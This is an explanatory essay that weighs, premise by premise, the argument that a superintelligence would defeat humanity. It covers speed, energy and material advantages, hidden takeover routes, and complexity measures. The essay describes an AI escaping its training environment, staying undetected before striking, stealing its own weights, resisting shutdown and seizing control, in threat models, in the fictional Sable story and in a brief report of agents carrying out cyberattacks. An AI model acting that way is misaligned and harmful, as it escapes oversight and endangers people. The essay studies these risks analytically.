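# Would a Superintelligence Win Any Conflict with Humanity? Arguments from Superior Thought, Energy and Material

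## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. None exists yet, but several writers on AI risk hold that humanity would lose a conflict with one. They usually argue that the AI would plan and design better than people can, and that it would use that lead to gather more energy and more machines. This is an asymmetry argument, which infers the winner of a conflict from one side's large advantage without describing how the conflict would go.

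The strong form of the claim is that humans could not win. The philosopher Forrest Landry comes close to this in *Transcript of EP 181*, a 2023 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show podcast. He argues that no animal can stop a bulldozer and no tree makes a substance that will stop a saw. In his view, machines would have the same lopsided advantage over people that human technology has over the natural world, however people organised against them. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay against the present course of AI development, refers in similarly absolute terms to a superintelligence that "we absolutely will not control".

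The weaker form of the claim is that humans would be very unlikely to win. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, imagines a more intelligent species that wants humanity's resources. "I expect the more intelligent one wins," he says in The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025). When BBC Science Focus asked the defence analyst Paul Scharre about an AI that declared war, he replied by asking whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans.

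Many writers make a weaker claim than either. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, an introductory text, says that a superintelligence "could win" and "may well put together a winning plan". A second version goes a little further, calling it "pretty clear" that a strongly superhuman AI could take control. Wolf Tivy, in Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, warns only that people might have to fight a war to shut such a program down and "might not be able to win".

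These versions of the claim call for different evidence. A single physically possible way for humans to win is enough to refute the strong form, and it is easy to imagine one. For example, an AI might run in a single building whose staff notice the danger and cut the power within a minute. The writer Erik Hoel makes the general point in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, where he argues that from some positions no player can win, however clever. Such examples don't refute the weaker form, which depends on how likely a conflict is to begin from such a position. "Could win" is the easiest version to defend and the least informative, since it is true even of a side with a one in ten chance of winning.

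### Superintelligence and its three kinds

The definition at the head of this section follows Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that made the word standard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, uses nearly the same definition, "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Both definitions require an AI to far outperform humans across a wide range of tasks. A chess program that no human can beat is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

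Both definitions also concern only thinking. A superintelligence on a sealed computer, with no network connection and no robots, would still be a superintelligence. So the claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict is not true by definition, and anyone who makes the claim has to argue that better thinking would lead to greater power. This is easy to miss when people use "intelligence" more broadly. AISafety.info reasonably uses the word for "any traits that go into making effective decisions", but if the word came to mean whatever lets a side prevail, the claim would be circular.

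One of the three kinds of superintelligence Bostrom distinguishes is *speed superintelligence*, which can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. He illustrates it by comparing a neuron, which fires at most about 200 times a second, with a processor that runs at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. *The Problem*, a more recent statement of the case for concern, gives the same figure but concedes that today's hardware uses far more energy than a brain for comparable work. This ratio of component speeds is not an estimate of how much faster a machine would think, because nobody knows how many transistor operations one human thought would take. Even a far smaller speedup would be large in practice, since a mind running a thousand times faster than a person's would get through a year of thought in under nine hours.

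A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing person or institution across many general fields. No single member has to be cleverer than a human. The idea suits AI because software is easy to copy, so anyone with one capable system and enough chips can run a great many copies of it.

A *quality superintelligence* thinks at least as fast as a human and is vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees. It would have ideas that humans could not reach even with plenty of time, whereas greater speed or numbers only add more thinking of a familiar kind. This kind of superintelligence is the hardest to measure and is probably the one meant in comparisons with chimpanzees.

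An AI might have one of these leads without the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known recent statement of the claim, write that strong superiority on "one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage (*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, in the book's online supplement). As evidence, they cite the history of human groups repeatedly using fairly small leads in science, technology and planning to great effect. But those groups already had soldiers, food and ships of their own, and it is an open question how far this history applies to an AI that has none.

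### Conflict and decisive strategic advantage

AISafety.info describes conflict as attempted takeover, which it says depends on how strong the AI is. A weak AI that wanted control of the world might obey, one about as powerful as humanity might make deals, and one that was powerful enough might try to seize control. Takeover is the central case, but a slightly wider definition is more useful. A *conflict* here is a contest in which an AI and humanity want incompatible things and each acts to stop the other from getting its way. It may involve weapons, theft, blackmail, bribery or hacking, and humans may also use the courts or the off switch. An AI that resists being shut down is in conflict with the people trying to shut it down, even if neither side uses violence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps's university press, goes further and imagines a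 "phantasmal war" in which the target is the cohesion of society.

The definition does not require all humans to be on the same side. People who make the chimpanzee comparison usually assume this, since they imagine the world's chimpanzees banding together. But an AI could hire people if it had money, or recruit them with a good story.

The definition excludes slow displacement without a contest, which affects how to read the strongest wording in the literature. Landry's theory is about this kind of displacement. As *Substrate Needs Convergence* summarises it, self-sufficient machine systems would face evolutionary pressure to expand and would, over the long term, make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. This could happen without a campaign or an attack. Whether or not the theory is right, it supports a claim about who would remain after a very long time, and someone could accept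 it and still think that humans would win a fight next year.

A winning lead is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an agent has one depends on its situation. For example, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The same AI could therefore have a decisive advantage over an unprepared humanity but not over one that had AI systems of its own.

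The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 shows how hard the term is to apply. Some readers of Bostrom think the United States could have dominated the world if it had struck Soviet cities in the first year and quickly replenished its small stock of bombs. Others doubt it, because the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army. The answer is still unclear, even though historians know far more about that case than anyone knows about a future AI.

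Domination also requires more than destruction. If an AI launched an attack that ended human civilisation and also destroyed the AI, it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, but humanity would still have lost. A broader term for humanity's defeat is *disempowerment*, the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive.

### Information, energy and matter

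Writers credit a superintelligence with many advantages, and systems theory's old distinction between matter, energy and information helps to sort them. Systems theorists often treat these three as the fundamental categories, according to *Physical Relationships among Matter, Energy and Information* (Umpleby, 2007). In 1978 the biologist and psychologist James G. Miller built his theory of living systems on them. In Miller's account, everything from a cell to a nation processes all three. A company, for example, turns raw materials into products, uses fuel and electricity to run its machines and heat its buildings, and handles information such as orders, advertisements and accounts.

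Information differs in kind from energy and matter. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, whom Umpleby quotes, explained this using the ancient contrast between form and substance. Their conservation laws concern substance, while ideas, organisation and pattern are matters of form. You can copy a plan without using up the original, which you cannot do with a tonne of steel or a barrel of oil.

Information still needs a physical carrier, such as ink, sound waves or charge on a chip. In the 1960s, the physicist Hans Bremermann proposed a theoretical limit on how fast a given mass can process information. The energy of a mass *m* is *E* = *mc*², and a photon of frequency *f* has energy *E* = *hf*, where *h* is Planck's constant. If one photon counts as one bit, setting the two equal gives a maximum rate of *mc*²/*h*, or about 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram. Real machines are so far below this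 limit that it gives humans no practical help in a conflict, but it does show that thinking requires matter and energy. The cybernetician Ross Ashby used the limit to show that some early computer strategies for recognising patterns were physically impossible because they required too much computation.

Applied to a conflict, the distinction gives three possible advantages:

- *Pattern complexity*, on the side of information, is the range and quality of the models, plans and designs that a side can produce and use.
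- *Energy control* is the power, in watts, that a side can direct to its own ends and keep the other side from cutting off.
- *Material advantage* is a lead in physical means, such as machines, factories, weapons, chips and bodies that obey.

Writers on AI risk do not generally organize their case around thought, energy and material. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, comes closest. It puts machines ahead in intelligence, energy and the hardness of their materials, and calls the relation "asymmetric". Its energy argument is that reactions in carbon-based life run between about −100 and 500 degrees Celsius, and reactions that form silicon compounds between about 500 and 3,000, so machine life would operate at higher energies and biological life could not hold it back. This difference in temperature does not show who would control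 the energy. People currently run every furnace that works at those higher temperatures, including the ones that make chips. Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, also uses the three categories in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023). He says that a growing economy needs energy, materials and technology, or "information", and that human problem-solving has always gone together with energy and materials. He is writing about economic growth and its costs, and makes no prediction about a war with an AI.

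The sorting shows that the claim rests mainly on superior thought. AISafety.info lists ways an AI might gain the upper hand: making money in financial markets, persuading and deceiving people, breaking into computers, copying itself onto other machines, or developing weapons with the help of robots or hired people. Every item starts from better thinking, rather than from an AI that already owns a power station or an army, and most of them then turn that thinking into something physical. Here, *conversion* means turning a lead in thinking into energy and material. *Control Information Theory*, a cybernetics paper, describes a related idea called "control information", the know-how to acquire and use matter and energy for a purpose. It proposes measuring control information by the amount of available energy that a given piece of information can control in a given context. The context matters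 because a reactor design controls a great deal of energy for someone with uranium and a workforce, but none for someone without them.

### From Good to "We'd Lose"

The argument starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good wrote that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. His paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, and it does not predict a war. Good raised the worry only as a proviso that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

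Bostrom made the proviso his main subject. Gorillas are stronger than humans, yet their fate now depends more on humans than on themselves, and Bostrom argued that humanity's fate would depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. He allowed that humans have one advantage the gorillas never had, because humans make the first move. Holden Karnofsky later stated the claim about conflict bluntly in the title of a Cold Takes post, *AI could defeat all of us combined*, part of a series about AI systems "disempowering humans entirely".

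Yudkowsky and Soares devote Chapter 6 of their book, "We'd Lose", to the claim. The chapter's online page lists the questions it takes up: how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, whether the argument relies on technology that physics forbids, and whether a decisive technological lead would take a long time to develop. The last three are all doubts about conversion, so they evidently expect readers to accept that the AI would think better but to doubt what is supposed to follow from that.

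### Hostility and timing

The claim concerns only whether a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity if one occurred. People often confuse it with two other claims, that a superintelligence would be hostile and that one will arrive soon. The chance of humanity losing such a conflict is the product of three probabilities: that someone builds a superintelligence, that there is a conflict if they do, and that the AI wins if there is a conflict. A person could put the last at 99 percent and still feel fairly safe because they thought a conflict very unlikely.

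Humans could also lose control without the AI being hostile. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, argues that human preferences would stop mattering once humans could no longer enforce them, whatever the system felt about humanity. Motives do, however, affect the *starting position*, which is what each side has, knows and depends on when the conflict begins. An AI that wanted control and could choose its moment would wait until it expected to win, so the conflicts that happened would tend to begin when conditions favored it.

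In a 1965 paper, Good judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Whether his date was right has no bearing on who would win a conflict. Some forecasters now give a substantial probability to superintelligence before 2030.

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems work for long stretches as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved famous conjectures in mathematics. This year some of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environments where the company was training them and carried out cyberattacks. No system yet outperforms humans in virtually every domain, and all of them depend on people to make their chips and supply their electricity.

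## The argument, premise by premise

Proponents of the claim rarely set out their argument in steps. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares never cleanly lay out their premises. In terms of thought, energy and material, the argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence would be far ahead of humanity in pattern complexity.
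2. It could convert that lead into energy control and material advantage.
3. It would do so before humans could stop it.
4. A side that is far ahead in pattern complexity, energy control and material advantage wins a conflict.
5. So humans would lose.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, so anyone who thinks humans could win has to reject at least one of them. Most of the dispute is about conversion and the human response, which are both matters of cause and effect. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides differed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. Across all topics, speakers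 left nearly a third of their causal premises unstated, but fewer than one in ten of their factual ones.

### Evidence for each premise

The premise about pattern complexity is close to true by definition, since planning and design are cognitive work and a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all of it. But an AI could plan better than any living person and still fall short of eight billion people with their institutions, records and software. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by describing an AI "smarter than humanity collectively", a phrase that Kraus (2025) quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare. An AI's victories over single experts are therefore weak evidence for the premise, and contests against large teams with time, money and their own AI tools would be better evidence.

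Proponents support the conversion premise partly with examples. AISafety.info points out that Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, made billions in a way that did not require being human, and it expects a superintelligence to chain many such methods together. The "We'd Lose" chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies more on the prospect of new inventions. Its best guess, which Quirk quotes in the review *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, is that the AI would attack with "weird technology" that people had not thought possible, much as the Aztecs faced guns.

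The book's online supplement offers living things as proof that such technology can exist. Its page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes algae as solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares treat biology as a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution works through small changes that must each be beneficial immediately, while a designer can make several changes together. Living things are good evidence that physics permits microscopic factories, but much weaker evidence about how long a designer would need to make a new kind, or whether a designer without a laboratory could make one at all. The useful evidence on those questions is how much money, access and equipment agents have gained, and how quickly, when they began with little except know-how.

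The premise that conversion would outrun the human response requires the AI to gather enough machines and power to survive whatever humans do before humans can notice and act effectively. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues from speed. It pictures the AI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. It credits this nation with two hundred years of scientific progress every week, and expects it to win for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century. But that figure is a rate of thinking, and *The Problem* concedes that technology would come more slowly because it needs tests.

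The supplement page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* makes the same concession, using a shopping trip as an example. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, making it only two and a half times as fast, and no car could make it more than three times as fast. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a fast thinker would also work on the slow part, by finding answers in old data, running many tests at once or building quicker instruments. How much this would help depends on the laboratory work involved, and probably differs for software, germs and steel.

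Secrecy could matter more than speed. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" before it strikes. If humans notice nothing, they won't respond, and the AI can take years to prepare. Evidence on this premise therefore includes how reliably people detect misbehaving software and how fast companies and governments act once they know.

Some critics add that humans would have help from other AIs. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, in one of the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Kraus notes that there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a full superintelligence emerges. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to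 steer any of these agents well enough to keep them on the human side. AISafety.info leaves the case of several powerful AIs out of its main argument, but says in a footnote that they might hold each other in check or team up against humanity. The omission matters a lot, because an AI with equally clever rivals may have no great lead in pattern complexity over the side it is fighting.

The premise that a side far ahead in thought, energy and material wins is the hardest to deny, and someone who accepts the earlier premises has little room to reject it. Control of energy includes the ability to stop the other side from cutting off the supply, so a side with a great lead in it has already won part of the conflict. Military history and combat mathematics can help show how large the leads must be, and whether a losing side with nuclear weapons could still deny the winner anything worth having.

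People who do not fear a rogue AI often accept the same reasoning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that applies it to countries. Its supporters think that the first state to automate AI research would gain a growing lead, turn that lead into new weapons and then disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. They agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about conversion but disagree about whether the AI would stay under its owner's control. Supporters of what the paper calls the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work but not to produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. If they are right, conversion fails both for a state that owns a superintelligence and for a superintelligence acting alone.

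### Foreseeing a win without foreseeing the moves

Proponents do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win, and they think they do not need to. AISafety.info compares the situation to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. Anyone can predict that he will beat an amateur, even though reliably predicting his moves would require being as good as he is.

Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, has a more formal version in its entry *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It holds that our probabilities for a smarter agent's actions don't fully capture our beliefs about the results. Suppose an amateur thinks that Carlsen will play one of three moves, and judges that each would leave the game even. Averaging over the three moves gives Carlsen an even chance, but the amateur should put his chance far higher, because Carlsen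 will have a reason for his move that the amateur cannot see. The extra confidence comes entirely from what the amateur knows about Carlsen rather than from the position on the board.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a wider distinction between "easy calls" and "hard calls". An ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can trace the path of every molecule, and any given lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, whichever numbers come up. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but think predicting its method is a hard call. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, another review, describes a parable from the book with the same point. Two million years ago, the gods of the various species are competing for dominion. An obscure ape god baffles the smallpox god and the others by announcing that he has already won because his creatures have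 learned to think.

Each of the everyday forecasts rests on many similar cases or a well-tested theory. Physicists know how heat spreads, lotteries publish their odds, and Carlsen has played thousands of recorded games. No AI has ever fought humanity, so a forecast about that conflict has to draw on other contests and is reliable only to the extent that they resemble it. A game against Carlsen also starts with equal pieces, and even he would lose to an amateur if he gave up enough of his at the start.

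AISafety.info says the argument requires a space of strategies large and complex enough for a better player to find surprising ones. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition because, as *What is Vinge's principle?* explains, it is a solved game with a ceiling on how well anyone can play. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies.

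A domain that meets the condition is called "rich". According to the glossary entry *rich domain*, a domain is rich relative to our intelligence if it is too large and irregular for us to search all the best strategies, and if its known mechanics do not let us easily place absolute bounds on what can happen. The entry ranks domains from tic-tac-toe on paper, through chess and Go, up to the internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe in the real world ranks above Go because a player who can act in the world can do more than mark squares. Arbital gives the example of a program that makes its transistors work as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. *real is rich* lists similar moves for chess, including bribing the referees and drugging the other player.

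AISafety.info considers the real world "plenty complex", and this is surely right for an AI with internet access, money and months to spare. An AI whose operators are ready to switch it off has far fewer strategies available, and the operators might be able to list them. The condition therefore has to hold for the part of the world that the AI can affect in the time it has. Complexity can also hurt the AI. Unlike a chess player, who sees the whole board, someone carrying out a plan across several countries can't see everything that affects it, so the plan can fail for reasons no one foresaw.

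### Starting positions, definitions and the word "impossible"

"For every starting position, some level of intelligence wins" sounds much like "some level of intelligence wins from every starting position". They are different claims. Every lock has a key that opens it, but it does not follow that one key opens every lock. If *W*(*i*, *s*) means that an AI of intelligence *i* wins from starting position *s*, the two claims are:

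- ∀*s* ∃*i* *W*(*i*, *s*): for every position there is a level that wins from it.
- ∃*i* ∀*s* *W*(*i*, *s*): there is one level that wins from all of them.

Suppose that positions can get worse for the AI without limit, and that each worse position takes a higher level of intelligence to win. Every position is then winnable at some level, but no single level is enough for all of them. If there are only finitely many positions, each winnable at some level, and extra intelligence never hurts, then the highest level that any of them requires is enough for all of them.

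Both claims are false if, as Hoel argues, there are positions from which no player can win. But the argument needs neither claim, because it requires only that the superintelligence someone actually builds would win from the position it would be in. Remarks about what a smart enough AI could do support this only if they come with a reason to think that the AI someone builds would be smart enough. Kraus makes a related point about the microscopic factories in the book, which he thinks might be hard to invent, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

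The supplement sometimes leaves out the position. According to its page *Will there be warning shots?*, once a rogue superintelligence exists as an opponent, humanity "has essentially already lost". Read literally, this means a superintelligence wins from every position. A more charitable reading is that it would not reveal itself as an opponent until its position was good. This is plausible, but it is an extra premise about secrecy and timing, and it could be false if the AI's makers were watching it closely.

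A definition can also contain a hidden premise. *The Problem* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". If military capacity means weapons and the power to use them, such an AI would win a war by definition, because the definition already assumes conversion. An AI that out-thought everyone but owned no factories would not yet count as a superintelligence. If military capacity means only skill at strategy and command, the definition doesn't assume conversion, which still needs an argument. The book's definition avoids the problem, since an AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task" might own nothing.

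One way to check whether the argument is circular is to replace "superintelligence" with its definition. The claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity could be false if the word means an AI that thinks far better than any human, but it could hardly be false if the word means an AI that is stronger than humanity.

To show that a human victory is impossible, rather than unlikely, proponents would have to show that every human strategy fails. Mathematicians can do this for a solved game by accounting for every line of play. A law of physics would also be enough if humans could win only by breaking it. Neither kind of proof is available for a conflict with an AI. Such a conflict is a rich domain, meaning that its known mechanics do not easily set absolute bounds on what can happen. Proponents who argue that critics cannot rule out an unforeseen AI plan therefore cannot rule out an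 unforeseen human plan either.

People can be highly confident without a proof. Nobody has solved chess, but nobody expects a human to beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. It is hard, though, for an argument with several uncertain premises to justify that much confidence by itself. Suppose someone is sure that the AI would be ahead in pattern complexity, and gives each of the other three premises a 90 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that humans lose is then at least 73 percent (0.9³), and could be higher because the AI might also win in some way that the argument does not cover. For the argument alone to support 99 percent, each of the three premises would need about 99.7 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that easy calls can go wrong. Quirk notes that they cite Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

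### Many routes or many steps

Suppose an AI has five independent routes to victory, each with a 20 percent chance of working. All five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so at least one works about 67 percent of the time. Now suppose the AI has a single plan with five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working. The plan needs every step, so it succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, again about 33 percent.

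Proponents usually have many routes to takeover in mind. MIRI's researchers write that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once, and that "only one of them needs to work". Quirk finds the same idea in the "We'd Lose" chapter, and warns that a reader can focus so much on the implausibility of one route that they forget the others.

Critics usually have a chain of steps in mind. Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that takes over the world, and Kraus treats each obstacle in the story as a chance to stop it. Researchers could treat it as a warning sign when Sable starts thinking in a language they cannot read, and respond. The company could do more to stop Sable from stealing its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and biolabs could tighten their security. These obstacles come before Sable turns itself into a full superintelligence,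 so they bear more on whether an AI would reach a strong position than on what it could do from one.

A real conflict would probably involve several routes, each with several steps. Five independent routes, each with five steps at 80 percent, give the AI an 86 percent chance of winning. If each step has only a 50 percent chance, the figure falls to 15 percent, but a hundred such routes would raise it to 96 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the number of routes and the difficulty of the steps, and nobody has measured either.

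The routes are also unlikely to be independent. Almost all of them require the AI to stay undetected for a while and to keep its chips running. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that humans detect the AI early and stop everything, and that otherwise each of five routes independently has a 40 percent chance of working. Each route then has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 46 percent, compared with 67 percent if the routes were fully independent. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, it would be 20 percent. One failed attempt could also ruin the others by alerting people.

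The steps of a plan depend on each other too, and this tends to help the AI. An AI clever enough to get past four obstacles can probably get past a fifth. If the five steps always succeeded or failed together, the plan would work 80 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. A good planner also adapts. *The Problem* stresses this with the example of Stockfish, which changes its plan as soon as an opponent blocks it. If the AI gets one independent second try at each step, each step's chance of success rises to 96 percent and the whole plan's rises to 82 percent. The second try may well be harder, though, if humans have noticed the failure and closed the gap.

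### Testing a claim that names no method

However many routes to victory a critic rules out, a proponent can always say that a superintelligence would find another, so the claim cannot be refuted this way. Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's work "fundamentally untestable" and compare it to theology. They mainly criticize the theory that AIs would have alien motives, but the complaint applies at least as well to unnamed methods of attack.

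An appeal to physics does not always settle the dispute. An episode of the SSC Podcast (2025), based on a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a typical exchange. Skeptics object that nobody can do what is physically impossible, however smart they are. Speculators reply that everything looks impossible to someone not smart enough to figure it out, like a chimpanzee that feels safe in a tree because it cannot imagine a helicopter. This reply is fair when the physics is uncertain, but without some limit it could be used to defend any prediction.

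Proponents use the chess comparison to answer the charge that their claim is untestable because it names no method. "Carlsen will win" names no moves, yet a single game could refute it. They also have a practical reason to stay general, since critics tend to attack the details of any example they give. They are right that a forecast can be testable without naming a method, and a human victory would refute the claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. Unlike with a chess game, though, nobody can run this test safely, because if humanity lost, the result would come too late to be of use.

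Parts of the argument can be tested much earlier. Barnett and colleagues point out that there is a continuum between agents with no power and agents that could easily take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody can simply switch it off but it cannot conquer the world. If AIs pass through this middle range, people will be able to see how much money, computing power and influence a given lead in thinking brings, and how soon anyone notices. Proponents could say beforehand which results would lower their confidence in conversion.

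Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of evidence to be of limited use. They see a sharp gap between AIs too weak to defeat humanity and AIs that would succeed if they tried, so good results from before the gap might not hold after it. Kraus objects that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp gap. He suggests they may be assuming a threshold like the one that separated human intelligence from chimpanzee intelligence, and he considers it far from certain that AI will cross one.

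## Pattern complexity: what it means to out-think an opponent

The argument that an AI would win starts from a large lead in pattern complexity, but the definition of that term gives no way to measure the size of that lead. Computer science has several candidate measures, but the best known ranks random noise above any plan of the same length.

### Measuring a plan

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the object and stops. A million zeros score very low, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost always score about as high as a string of that length can, because they contain no regularity that would let the program avoid listing them all. A written plan falls in between, since words and arguments repeat and constrain each other. Random coin tosses would therefore almost always score higher than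 a plan of the same length by the best general staff in history. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett concludes that this quantity is best thought of as a measure of randomness.

Bennett's own measure, *logical depth*, is roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce an object from a nearly shortest description of it. Strings of zeros and coin tosses are both shallow because a program can print them directly. The second million digits of pi may be deep because the short program that prints them requires a lot of computing first, but nobody has proved that they are. Bennett's later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, formally defines an object as *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps could be shortened by at least *s* bits. Any quick explanation of such an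 object therefore has to assume a lot. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) illustrates the idea with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is harder to construct than a random string.

Depth is closer to what people have in mind when they imagine a plan that no human could have thought of. Bennett also showed that depth obeys a "slow growth law": a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process is very unlikely to. A side that wants the results of long thought must either do the thinking or copy them from someone who has, which is much faster. In Bennett's example, a bacterium falls into a flask of sterile nutrient and multiplies. The first bacterium adds nearly all the depth, and its billions of descendants add very little. A stolen blueprint also brings in depth all at once, so a side can quickly lose its lead.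 Copying can help either side, and an AI that learns from human writing starts with the results of centuries of human thought.

But a deep plan isn't necessarily a good one. Fossils are deep, and the output of a long calculation that started from a mistake might be too. In a conflict, the quality of a plan matters more than how much work went into it.

Yudkowsky's measure, *optimization power*, deals with quality by looking at results. In the 2008 blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*, he ranks all the possible outcomes by how much an agent prefers them and finds the share that are at least as good as the one it got. The score in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that share:

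optimization power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, gives an example. Someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes has landed in the top quarter, which counts as 2 bits of optimisation. Reaching the best 1 of 1,024 outcomes takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Ten yes-or-no decisions also have 1,024 possible combinations. If only one combination gives the best result, a person who guesses will find it about once in a thousand attempts. A planner who gets each decision right 90 percent of the time will get all ten right 35 percent of the time, and one who is right 99 percent of the time will do so 90 percent of the time. A small advantage on each decision can therefore become a large one over a whole plan. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, makes the same point about chess,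 where a slight advantage in choosing each move leads to almost certain victory.

Optimization power counts results that an agent may owe to something else. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* added that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a person's score could depend largely on where they are. A general who thinks poorly but has ten times as many tanks as the enemy would score very well. If pattern complexity meant optimization power in a war against humanity, the side with more of it would win by definition, and the argument would be circular.

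Yudkowsky agreed that raw bits are not the same as intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The natural way to isolate thinking is to give two planners the same means and compare how well each does, as in chess, where both players start with the same pieces. This is the most useful way to interpret a lead in pattern complexity. The comparison helps in thinking about the problem, but nobody can calculate it, and Yudkowsky accepts that exact values are out of reach for the vast majority of real problems.

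Even a correct score would not settle who wins. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit. A side far behind in planning could still win if it controlled such a switch and knew which way to turn it.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) contains the nearest thing to a theorem that the side with more responses wins. It describes a game between D, a source of disturbances, and R, a regulator trying to keep things as they should be. In a conflict, D is the attacker and R is the defender. They play on a table with a row for each attack and a column for each response. D picks a row, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. Ashby assumes that a given response never produces the same outcome against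 two different attacks.

Suppose there are eight attacks and four responses, and the defender wants the outcome "safe". Each column can contain "safe" only once, so at most four attacks have a response that leads to it. The other four attacks must lead to something else. Even on the most favorable table possible, then, the defender faces at least two different outcomes. In general, with *r* attacks and *c* responses, there are at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

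*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

Here *V*, which Ashby calls *variety*, is the base-two logarithm of the number of possibilities. Eight attacks have 3 bits of variety and four responses have 2, so the outcomes have at least 1 bit, meaning there are at least two of them. If the eight attacks are equally likely, the defender is safe at most half the time. To be safe from all eight, it would need eight responses, which illustrates Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety.

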